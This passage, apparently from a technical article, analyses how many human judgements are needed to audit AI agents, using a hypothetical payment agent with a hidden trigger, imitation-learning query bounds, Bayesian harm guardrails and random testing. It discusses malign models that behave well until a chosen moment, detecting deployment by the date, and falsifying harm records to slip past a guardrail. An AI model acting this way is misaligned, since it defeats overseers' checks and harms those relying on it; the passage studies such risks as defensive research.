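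Michael Cohen, one of the authors of the underlying paper, objected that the symmetry does not last, but the surviving hypotheses are still symmetrical among themselves. If the human sides with the majority on the first decision, the answer deletes only the hypothesis that objected. This leaves N − 1 hypotheses and N − 1 decisions, and each remaining hypothesis still objects exactly once, so the learner faces the same problem at a slightly smaller size. If T(N) is the number of questions in the worst case, then

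T(N) = 1 + T(N − 1), with T(1) = 0,

and so T(N) = N − 1. The final decision needs no question, because only one hypothesis is left and it must be correct. The asymmetry that Cohen pointed out therefore saves exactly one question out of N.

Cohen also called the example unrealistic. Cohen argued that if the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, it would contradict at least half of the wrong hypotheses that started out more probable than the truth. While observations keep eliminating hypotheses at this rate, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Cohen was not convinced that this phase ever ends. If it does, the remaining hypotheses can predict everything correctly but deliberately err at different moments.

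The payment class starts in that second phase, since every faulty variant handles ordinary invoices perfectly. The relevant N is therefore the number of hypotheses left after ordinary evidence has ruled out the others, which may be much smaller than the original class. Cohen expected even these to overlap, because some moments are much better than others for a harmful action, and several hypotheses would predict it at the same moment. A single question would then rule out all of those. Whether failures cluster in this way is an empirical question that the counting argument cannot settle.

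### How often the rule flags a case

In the payment class, every new reference number is the trigger of one surviving variant, so the rule flags it. The rule keeps flagging new numbers until every number has appeared or a judgement has found the trigger.

Only repeated numbers get through without a judgement, so the consensus rule does no better than keeping a list of the numbers already checked, which requires no knowledge of the class. At the firm that handles ten million requests a day, with all reference numbers equally likely, all but about 76 of the numbers would come up on the first day. Judging them as they arrived would take about 22,000 investigators working eight-hour shifts. By the second day, the firm would have paid for nearly the whole audit, and the rule would flag almost nothing.

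The flag rate is the probability that a random input falls in the surviving models' *disagreement region*. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) defines this region, for any class, as the set of inputs on which at least two members give different answers. If the safe model is among the survivors, the region is the union of the surviving triggers. The payment triggers are individually rare but together cover every reference number, so the flag rate starts at 100%.

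If the auditor knew that a trigger had to begin with ten zeros, only 1,024 of the 20-bit numbers would be possible triggers, though each would be as rare as before. The rule would flag about one request in a thousand at first, and none after 1,024 judgements, or about 171 hours of work.

The number of judgements can also depend on the order of the cases. For thresholds, an auditor who can choose the cases needs only one judgement, at the highest reference number. But if a safe agent's requests arrive in ascending order, the rule flags all 1,048,576 of them, because each clean judgement rules out only the variant whose failures start at that number. In random order, the rule flags about 14 requests on average, because it flags a request only if its number is higher than every number judged so far.

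*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that the limit of |H| − 1 is exact whenever, for every group of two or more models in the class, there is an input on which one member differs from all the others. An adversary can then always find a case whose judgement deletes only one model. Thresholds and single exceptions both satisfy this condition.

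### Allowing a few failures

The main contribution of Sayedi and colleagues is a method for learners that may make up to k mistakes. It needs at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1))

judgements. The idea is to follow the majority when the minority is small and to ask for a judgement when the minority is large.

For a class of 2^20 models and one permitted mistake, the learner uses a threshold of 1,024, the square root of the class size. If fewer than 1,024 surviving models disagree with the majority, the learner follows the majority. Otherwise it requests a judgement, which eliminates at least 1,024 models whichever side is wrong, so there can be at most 1,024 such judgements. If the learner follows a wrong majority, it has made its one mistake, and fewer than 1,024 models survive. The consensus rule can then finish with fewer than 1,024 further judgements, so the total is at most 2,048.

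With three permitted mistakes, the dividing line starts at 2^15, or 32,768. The learner can request at most 32 judgements before its first mistake, and that mistake leaves at most 32,768 models. The learner then lowers the line to 1,024, and to 32 after a second mistake, requesting at most 32 judgements at each stage. After the third mistake, at most 32 models remain and the learner switches to the consensus rule. The four stages require at most 128 judgements in total. With 20 permitted mistakes, majority voting needs no judgements.

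Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle in which someone has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible and a limited supply of eggs. A person with one egg has to go up floor by floor, while a person with two can take large steps until the first egg breaks. The floors correspond to models, and there are k + 1 eggs. The best strategy for two eggs reduces the limit for one permitted mistake from 2,048 to about 1,448.

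### When one failure replaces every judgement

These limits apply to any class of the given size, but the payment class needs far fewer judgements. If the firm can accept one misdirected payment, it needs no judgements, because the first failure reveals the trigger. Sayedi and colleagues use the same class as their example, in which allowing a single mistake reduces the number of judgements from 2^n − 1 to zero.

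The firm's million judgements therefore serve only to prevent the first failure. At ten minutes each, they take 84 years of an investigator's work, so they are worth paying for only if one misdirected payment would do more harm than that work costs. That expense would be absurd for an ordinary invoice, but if a failure must never happen, no saving could justify accepting it.

This shortcut also requires someone to notice the failure. Balsubramani observes that a learner that is allowed mistakes must learn the right answer after every prediction, whereas the consensus rule needs it only for flagged cases. If no supplier ever complained about a missing payment, the agent would keep misdirecting payments and the firm would never learn which variant it had.

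Zhang and Chaudhuri define a measure that shows when a few permitted failures can replace the judgements. Their *extended Littlestone dimension* E(H, k) is the number of judgements and mistakes together that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner if that learner may make at most k mistakes. For a finite class with more than one member, and with H[x, y] again standing for the members that give the answer y on input x,

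E(H, 0) = 1 + max over x and y of E(H[x, y], 0),

and for k ≥ 1,

E(H, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min( E(H[x, y], k − 1), E(H[x, y′], k) ),

where y′ is the opposite answer to y, and x ranges over the inputs on which the members disagree. A class with one member has dimension 0.

The second formula describes one round of a game. The adversary shows the learner an input x and plans to reveal y′ if the learner abstains. If the learner abstains, the game continues with the models that answer y′ and with all k mistakes still available. If the learner predicts y′, the adversary declares that the answer is y, and the game continues with the other models and one fewer mistake available. The formula contains a minimum because the learner chooses the option that leads to the shorter game. The first formula has no minimum because a learner with no permitted mistakes has to abstain.

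In the payment class with k = 0, the adversary always answers "safe", which deletes one model at a time, and the dimension is 1,048,576. With k = 1, one of the learner's two options always leads to the answer "fails". That answer leaves a single model, so the game ends and the dimension is 1.

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that E(H, d) = d for any class H with finite Littlestone dimension d. A learner permitted d or more failures therefore needs no judgements. With fewer permitted failures, the number of judgements needed depends on the class. The table gives the worst-case total of judgements and failures for a class of 2^20 thresholds and for agents with at most one or at most three exceptions among 2^20 reference numbers.

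| Failures permitted | Thresholds | At most one exception | At most three exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 1,447 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 184 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 71 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |

For thresholds, each additional permitted failure reduces the number of judgements needed. The figures come from an exact formula by Zhang and Chaudhuri, in which the total is the largest t for which there are at most 2^20 ways to choose up to k + 1 items from t.

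If an agent can have up to three exceptions, permitting the learner one or two failures saves almost no judgements. With two permitted failures, an adversary can make the learner's first two predictions made without a judgement wrong. A third exception could still be at any remaining reference number, so the learner has to request a judgement on all of them. Two permitted failures therefore save only two of 1,048,576 judgements, while three make every judgement unnecessary. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if there are infinitely many inputs, no finite number of judgements is enough until the number of permitted failures equals the largest possible number of exceptions. An auditor who wants to save judgements by tolerating a few failures therefore has to know how many exceptions an agent can have.

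In these results, an adversary can choose every input. Yu and Blanchard study a milder setting in which some inputs are random draws from an unknown distribution and an adversary plants the others. Abstentions count against the learner only on random inputs. They construct a class of VC dimension 1 for which, given any learner, any number of rounds T and any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces an average of either at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 abstentions on random inputs. With α = 0 and a million rounds, a learner that averages less than 1/32 of a mistake must average at least 500,000 abstentions on random inputs. With α = 1/2, a learner that averages fewer than about 31 mistakes must still average at least 500 such abstentions.

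The number of judgements needed can also become large again if realizability fails only slightly. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a true rule that may differ from the best member of the class on up to l inputs. They prove that, even if the class has just one member, an adversary with an unlimited supply of inputs can force any number of judgements on a learner that is allowed fewer than l mistakes. With l = 1, the auditor knows how the agent behaves, except that it may act differently on one unknown input. This is the same situation as in the payment class, and an auditor who must not miss that input has to judge every input.

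## Weighing models by simplicity

The consensus rule lets any surviving model block a decision, however far-fetched. An auditor who considers some models much less likely than others could ignore the least likely ones and need fewer judgements. Simplicity is a common way to judge how likely a model is. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own, favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions.

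### Weights that halve with every bit

A *prior* gives each model a weight before any evidence arrives, and the weights add up to 1. Under a simplicity prior, a model with an L-bit description has a weight of about 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

In the payment class, a faulty variant has the safe model's description plus an exception clause. A 20-bit reference number takes 29 bits in the code described earlier, so each variant has at most 2^−29 times the safe model's weight. The 2^20 variants together have at most 2^−9, or 1/512, of that weight. Using 21-bit reference numbers would double the number of variants but halve the weight of each, so the total would stay the same.

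An auditor who trusts this prior would put the chance of a faulty agent below 1 in 500 before judging anything. Judging half of the reference numbers, which takes 42 years of work, would only halve that chance.

However, a prior is an assumption about which agents are likely and provides no evidence about the one under audit. The 29 bits that the exception clause adds won't deter a saboteur from planting a fault. If the auditor ignores every model below some weight and the agent is one of those, the auditor will never look for its trigger. A prior is more useful when the true model is known to be harmless and the danger is mistaking another model for it, as when an AI system learns to copy a trusted person.

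### A cautious imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda analyse such a system in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator chooses actions one at a time in an environment that never restarts, and it can query a demonstrator, who then chooses the action instead. The class contains every policy the demonstrator might be following, and the true model is the one the demonstrator does follow.

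After each query, the imitator multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to the demonstrator's action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each model's new weight is its *posterior weight*. When the imitator acts alone, the weights don't change, because its own actions provide no information about the demonstrator.

The imitator then ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and consults only a set of top models. With wₙ as the posterior weight of the nth model, this model belongs to the set if

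wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a small number that the designers choose. If all models weigh the same, the set contains 1/α of them.

The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one top model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1, and queries with probability 0.3. If every model predicts a single action with certainty, this procedure is the same as applying the consensus rule to the top models.

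The imitator is safe only while the true model stays in the top set. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that presented this work, described what can happen if α is too large. Suppose there are 10^10 equally likely models and α is 10^−4, so the imitator consults only 10,000 of them and probably omits the true one. All the others copy the demonstrator perfectly until some action would kill the demonstrator, and then they all output that action. The top models agree, so the imitator doesn't query. With α below 10^−10, the top set would include every model, and the true one would disagree with the rest, so the imitator would query.

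Let w be the true model's prior weight. The paper proves that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof uses the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation. A standard inequality for such quantities limits the chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/α to at most (1/w)/(1/α), or α/w. The paper therefore recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

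The main theorem on queries concerns θₜ, the probability of a query at step t. If |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

This is what it means for the query probability to converge to zero "in mean cube". A finite sum requires queries to become rare, but not to stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and infinitely many in total.

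α must be smaller than w, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Each extra bit in the demonstrator's description therefore multiplies the bound by 16. The paper calls this a weakness and leaves open whether a better bound exists.

The imitator did far better than the bound in a simulated example. The demonstrator works at a travel agency and describes a suitable restaurant for each of three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. A client quits once the recommendations are more than 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, with α set to 10^−14, the imitator made about 487 queries on average and no client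 quit. Clients needed a recommendation about 12,300 times per simulation, so the imitator queried the demonstrator on roughly one in 25.

If all these models start with equal weight, the theorem only limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10^50. The imitator learned quickly because its models make different predictions about ordinary requests, so almost every answer shifts weight between many of them. In the payment class, each answer affects only one variant.

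### How likely disasters remain

If the true model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Queries can raise the total probability slightly, because the demonstrator may choose the same action when queried. If the first model in the example above is the true one, the demonstrator chooses B with probability 0.1, and the combined system chooses it with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. In general, the combined probability is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, so it is zero for any action the demonstrator would never take.

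These small excesses multiply over many steps, and the paper's last theorem limits their combined effect. If an event within t steps would have probability p with the demonstrator always in charge, its probability with the imitator is at most roughly

t²s / (log(t²s/p))³,

where s is the right-hand side of the query bound. The full formula includes a further constant and a small correction. It covers only the case where the true model stays in the top set, and it assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action.

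The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With the travel agency's value of s, the bound for a single step falls below 1 only when p is less than about 10^(−10^16). The theorem proves that very unlikely disasters stay unlikely in principle, but it gives no usable number for an audit.

All of these results require realizability. The paper names this requirement and the need to choose α well as main weaknesses. Choosing α means estimating w, and the paper offers no general guidance on how to do so. It suggests letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while first, which quickly raises the true model's weight unless each wrong model errs only once, at a different time from the others.

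### Kosoy's query bound

In a comment on the forum post, Paul Christiano objected that the number of queries seemed to grow as 1/w, and that w was probably below 2^(−10^14). The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied by sketching an algorithm whose cost depends mainly on how w compares with the weight of *malign* models, which predict correctly until a deliberate error would do harm.

Let m be an upper limit on the total prior weight of all malign models, and let w now be a lower limit on the weight of the true one. Kosoy assumes for simplicity that there are two actions, 0 and 1, and that each model predicts one of them with certainty. The algorithm discards every model lighter than w at the start. At each step, p₀ is the prior weight of the surviving models that predict 0, and p₁ is the weight of those that predict 1. The algorithm

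- outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + m or p₁ = 0,
- outputs 1 if p₁ > p₀ + m or p₀ = 0, and
- queries the human otherwise.

A lead of more than m is safe because the malign models have a total weight of at most m, so the same side would win without them.

While the surviving weight is much larger than m, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the weight. This *halving phase* takes about log(1/m) queries. Once the surviving weight is no more than m, neither side can lead by more than m, and the algorithm queries unless all the models agree. Each query may then eliminate a single model of weight w. The *one-at-a-time phase* therefore takes about m/w queries, and the total is about

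log(1/m) + m/w.

Suppose m is 2^−10 and w is 2^−20. Ten queries reduce the surviving weight to at most 2m, so at most 2,048 models of weight w or more can remain. The algorithm therefore needs at most 2,057 queries. The consensus rule could need more than a million, because up to 2^20 models can each have a weight of 2^−20.

The sketch relies on four safety assumptions:

- The true model has a prior weight of at least w, and the designers know w.
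- The malign models have a total weight of at most m, and the designers know m.
- Any predictor that uses only non-malign models is safe.
- Querying the human in place of a safe action is also safe.

Kosoy thought that m and w would be hard to determine and wanted a formal justification for the third assumption. In an earlier comment, Kosoy pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if a different harmless model proposed each one. Christiano questioned the fourth assumption, asking whether many safe systems might all stop and wait for help at once.

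Christiano accepted the sketch's query count for a human who always acts predictably. He guessed that a human who acts partly at random would require closer to (m/w)² queries, because a malign model could shift probabilities slightly without making a clear error. The table shows both ratios when the malign models outweigh the true one by a given number of bits. The working time assumes ten minutes per judgement.

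| Gap in bits | m/w | Working time for m/w judgements | (m/w)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 171 hours | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 84 years | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 10^26 years | about 1.6 × 10^60 |

### How large the gap might be

Christiano considered it quite possible that m/w is 2^100 or more. He argued that in a model of a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 more bits than an effective malign one. It would be more surprising if their lengths were within 0.0000001% of each other (1,000 bits). This makes a gap of exactly zero implausible, but it doesn't show which model is shorter.

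Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to compute the truth to predict well, and also compute when and how to deviate. Removing the second computation leaves an honest model with a shorter description. The payment class fits this argument exactly, because every faulty variant is the safe model plus an exception clause. If the safe model is the true one, m/w is at most 1/512, and Kosoy's algorithm never queries.

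Christiano answered that part of a program can need a longer description than the whole. Suppose the true model is a detailed simulation of a human. A short program might generate that simulation and then run it, even though writing the simulation out directly would take more bits. A malign model could similarly contain a short procedure for discovering how the human behaves. Cohen could reply that an honest model might use the same procedure, but Christiano thought showing this was the hard part of the problem. If an honest model could always do so, designers could use the simplest model that fits the data and would need no queries.

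Cohen said that this was the most likely outcome, and that the research was a precaution in case he was wrong. Christiano thought he was clearly wrong about sufficiently large searches. A very short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve, and those beings might predict our observations correctly to gain influence over our decisions. Cohen was not convinced that such a program would avoid significant overhead.

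Part of that overhead is a description of where the learner's data appear in the simulated universe. Kosoy first argued that this description would keep m/w small, but later agreed with Christiano that beings who deliberately target learners at important moments could make it much shorter. Kosoy then proposed a prior that allows every model a long description, so that malign models gain nothing by shortening theirs. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy expected most flaws to change m and w by similar factors, leaving m/w roughly unchanged.

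Nobody in the discussion measured the gap, and its size depends partly on the description language. If changing the language can shift description lengths by 100 bits, the choice of language alone could create or remove a 100-bit gap. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* acknowledges that there is no clear standard for choosing the language.

### Does padding multiply the queries?

Cohen also argued that a large m/w need not mean many queries, because even if one malign model weighs 2^100 times as much as the true model, a single query at the moment it errs eliminates it. Christiano replied that if a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, padding it with up to 100 "garbage bits" gives about 2^100 malign models that are at most as long as the intended one. Cohen accepted this.

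Adding garbage bits to a model's description creates more descriptions but doesn't increase the number of queries an audit needs, because the padded copies all behave identically. The copies don't add much weight either. Each copy with 100 extra bits has 2^−100 of the original's weight, so all 2^100 copies together weigh only as much as the original.

Christiano also mentioned adding "useful bits", which can multiply the number of queries. If the extra bits specify when the model errs, 100 bits can describe 2^100 different moments, and an answer at one moment gives no information about the others. The number of queries still cannot exceed the number of decisions. In the payment example, 2^100 malign models could fail at only 1,048,576 different reference numbers, but a learner that has to ask about all of them saves no labour.

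### Would malign models fail together?

Cohen expected many malign models to err at the same especially good moments, so that one query would eliminate them all. Spreading the errors out would use up the humans' time and might help other malign models, but a model that erred at a poor moment would not itself benefit. Cohen compared spreading out the errors to a public good that nobody has a reason to provide.

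Christiano found this implausible for competent models. A moment is a good opportunity only if the learner is unlikely to query then, so a capable model would avoid moments when many others err. Christiano also gave a counting argument. Suppose humans will answer only a billion queries and face a billion competent malign models that want to do as much harm as possible. The humans should expect to suffer at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. If queries covered every better opportunity, none would be left to cover, and if they missed one, some model should have used it.

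This argument assumes a fixed budget of queries. Cohen replied that the learner queries whenever the top models disagree, rather than at moments chosen in advance. A malign model therefore triggers a query whether it errs alone or with many others. As long as the humans keep answering and the true model stays in the top set, no malign error succeeds, and the timing of errors affects only the number of queries. Christiano's argument shows what the humans risk if they stop answering early. Cohen was willing to accept an unlimited number of queries as long as they made up a small share of all decisions. By that standard, it would be a partial success if malign models postponed their errors for long enough.

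### Bounding the probability of harm

An imitator can do only what its demonstrator would do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar weights to a guardrail that rejects any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. Here the models in the class are theories about the world, and each gives its own estimate of that probability.

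They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule the member who is right. If the committee instead acts on its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

The guardrail takes the highest estimate of the probability of harm among the top theories, which it selects with the same α rule as the imitator. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ an acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, whatever action the agent proposes and however long it runs. If the true theory has a weight of 2^−20 and δ is 1%, α must be below about 10^−8, and the top set could contain 100 million theories of equal weight. Every extra bit in the true theory's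 description doubles that number.

A weaker version avoids constructing the top set. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of harm, takes the largest product and divides it by δw. With the same numbers, dividing by δw multiplies the product by about 100 million, so the result usually exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guarantee no longer needs a value for w. The guardrail can use the harm estimate of whichever theory has the largest product of posterior weight and estimated harm. Eventually the true theory has the largest posterior weight. Any other theory can then have a larger product only if it estimates more harm, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. However, the theorem doesn't bound the number of observations this takes, and Bengio and colleagues consider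 independent data unrealistic.

They also show that the posterior may never settle without realizability. Suppose a fair coin generates the data, but the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior then comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory infinitely often.

### The cost of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list of ten bits determines which features raise an action's average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is a candidate theory. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the episode, so the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Episodes otherwise last up to 25 steps. For comparison, one guardrail averaged the estimates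 of all the theories and another knew the true theory.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. No setting of α in the experiment was clearly better than averaging.

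The guardrail overestimated the probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, even when α was too large for the theorem to apply. But this was mostly true for relatively safe actions. When the true probability of harm was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

A large class makes this guardrail reject more actions rather than require more judgements. If the top set contained a theory for each reference number at which payment might be harmful, the guardrail would reject every payment. Rejecting a payment provides no evidence about whether it was safe, so the guardrail would never become less cautious. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but the guardrail would then depend on human judgements again.

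Even a perfect record of past harm cannot distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when someone records it. Both fit accurate records equally well, however many there are. If an agent later falsifies a record, the theory about records fits the data better. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the top set until the first falsification. If the theory about actual harm also treats falsification as harmful, the guardrail can reject the action before it happens.

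### When training produces only one network

These methods compare many models, but ordinary training produces a single neural network. In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that training resembles picking the most probable model, or the one easiest to find, and discarding the rest. If that model is malign, there is no other model to compare it with, and having a correct model in the class does not help if the search never finds it.

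*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* notes that the error bound for a predictor that averages over all models grows as log(1/w), while the bound for one that always follows the heaviest model grows as 1/w. If w is 2^−20, log(1/w) is about 20 and 1/w is about a million. In the worst case for the second predictor, many wrong models start out heavier than the true one, and the predictor follows each in turn until that model errs.

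Keeping many models also takes more computation. Christiano estimated that Kosoy's algorithm would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about m/w, because it has to run all the malign models that outweigh the true one. With a gap of 20 bits, every decision would require about a million runs. A run costs less than a judgement, but a million runs for every invoice would cost far more than the investigator.

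Kosoy suggested obtaining several models by training networks from different random starting points or with added noise. Another suggestion was to train a second network to make the opposite prediction and compare how easily training reaches each one. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that their differences seem to shrink as networks grow.

Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a network with the same fault. If the runs were independent, 100 networks would all have the fault only about once in 38,000 attempts. Otherwise, at least one sound network would give a different output, which would flag the case. But if the fault comes from something the runs share, such as their training data, all 100 networks may have it. Cohen agreed that such errors are possible and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

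Kosoy also proposed training one network to detect its own uncertainty. Training would take place in artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior, with rewards for confident correct predictions and none for requests for help. Hubinger objected that a malign network could behave well in training and use information such as the date to detect real use. Kosoy answered that if the real world is also a draw from that prior, there is no difference to detect. Hubinger doubted that this assumption would hold for any system capable enough to be useful.

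In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a single network to estimate the probabilities that a weighted set of theories would give, and using it as a guardrail. The training never rewards the network for what happens after people act on its predictions, so it does not directly favour a network that steers events.

Their safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. They group all possible networks by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when the weights are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

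probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

If one random network in a billion were dangerous (R) and training could increase that share at most a thousandfold (C), the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the network to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many queries, and that C is small because the training signal does not favour dangerous networks. They do not measure R or C, and the theorem assumes that C stays limited.

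The bound also measures danger by the ideal probabilities that the network is trained to match, so it offers no protection if the data are too poor to reveal a hazard. It applies only to harms that need many coordinated errors, so the argument for a small R does not cover a payment agent that fails at a single reference number.

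## Testing by random sampling

An auditor who doesn't trust any prior over models can still draw inputs at random, run the model on them and judge the results. This requires no list of possible faults and no realizability assumption. However, it only gives the auditor information about the model's failure rate on the distribution sampled.

### One fixed model

Suppose a model fails on a random input with probability p or more. It passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − p)^n, which is less than e^(−pn). To keep this probability down to d, the auditor needs

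n = ln(1/d)/p

tests without a failure. For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is almost exactly 3, so the auditor needs about 3/p tests. More confidence costs little. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, going from 95% to 99% raises the number of tests from 2,996 to 4,606. A lower failure rate costs much more, because halving p doubles the number of tests.

The formula also works for a model that can respond differently to the same input. The probability p then averages over the model's randomness as well as the choice of input, so one run per input is enough. If a judge recognises only half of the failures, the auditor needs twice as many tests.

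A faulty payment agent fails on one reference number in 1,048,576, so 3/p is about 3.1 million random runs. This is three times the number of reference numbers, but because random draws often repeat, the runs cover only about 95% of them. The auditor misses the fault if the trigger is among the other 5%. The runs take about 87 hours. Even if the auditor judges each number only once, the roughly 996,000 judgements would take 80 years. Judging every number would take 84 years and remove the 5% chance of missing the fault.

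A confidence of 95% means that the test catches 95% of faulty agents. The probability that an agent is faulty after passing also depends on how common faulty agents are among those tested. If 99 in every 100 agents from a supplier were faulty, about 83% of those that passed would be faulty.

### A whole class of models

This calculation assumes that nobody uses the test results to choose or change the model. Developers often do, by running several candidates on the same test set and releasing one that passes, or by retraining a model until it passes every test. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates that each fail once in a thousand requests, all on unrelated inputs. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing 2,996 tests, so about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Whichever one the developer releases will still fail once in a thousand requests.

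A longer test can allow for this choice. Let H be the class of models that the developer might end up with. At most |H| of them have a failure rate of p or more, and each of these passes n tests with probability below e^(−pn). The probability that any of them passes is therefore less than |H| · e^(−pn). Setting this equal to d gives

n = (ln |H| + ln(1/d))/p.

For the 100 candidates, this is about 7,600 tests. For a class of 2^20 models, with p = 0.001 and d = 0.05, it is about 16,900. With 95% confidence, every model in the class that passes all 16,900 tests has a failure rate below one in a thousand, so it doesn't matter how the developer chooses among them. The guarantee also holds if a platform swaps its model after the audit, provided the replacement is in H and would have passed the same tests.

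| Failure rate to rule out | One fixed model | Class of 2^20 models | Class of 2^40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 16,900 | 30,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 16.9 million | 30.7 million |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 3.1 million | 17.7 million | 32.2 million |

The number of random tests needed grows only linearly with description length. Each extra bit can double the number of bad models that might pass, but at p = 0.001, another 693 tests offset this by halving each one's chance of passing. This works because each random input has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing any given bad model, however many there are. In a class of single exceptions, an input can expose only one model, so the number of judgements needed to guarantee that no failure is missed doubles with each bit.

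The guarantee doesn't cover the single-exception agents, because their failure rate is far below one in a thousand. The 16,900 tests reach only about 16,700 different reference numbers, so any given faulty agent passes with a probability of about 98.4%. The auditor could include these agents by setting p to 2^−20, but the class formula then requires 17.7 million runs. Each extra bit in the reference number halves p and so doubles the factor 1/p in the formula, which means the required number of runs again grows exponentially with the length of the reference number.

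For a large neural network, the class term can be enormous. If the network takes 16 billion bits to describe, the formula gives about 11 trillion tests at p = 0.001. An auditor can avoid this by drawing new test inputs after training, when the model is fixed and 2,996 tests are enough again. If the model fails and the developer retrains it, the next audit needs another new sample. To keep the total risk of approving a bad model at 5% over ten attempts, the auditor can allow a 0.5% risk on each attempt, which takes about 5,300 tests per attempt.

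### Lessons from safety-critical software

The factor 1/p was already a serious obstacle to certifying aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per flying hour. This is not excessively strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure.

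*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If the system processes ten inputs a second, its failure probability is 2.78 × 10^−15 per input. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 10^15 inputs without a failure to verify this.

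Some engineers hoped to shorten the tests with *reliability growth models*, which fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs and then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. Extrapolating the curve, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

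Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve the system less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A program with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year, and repairing the fault behind each failure would barely change that rate.

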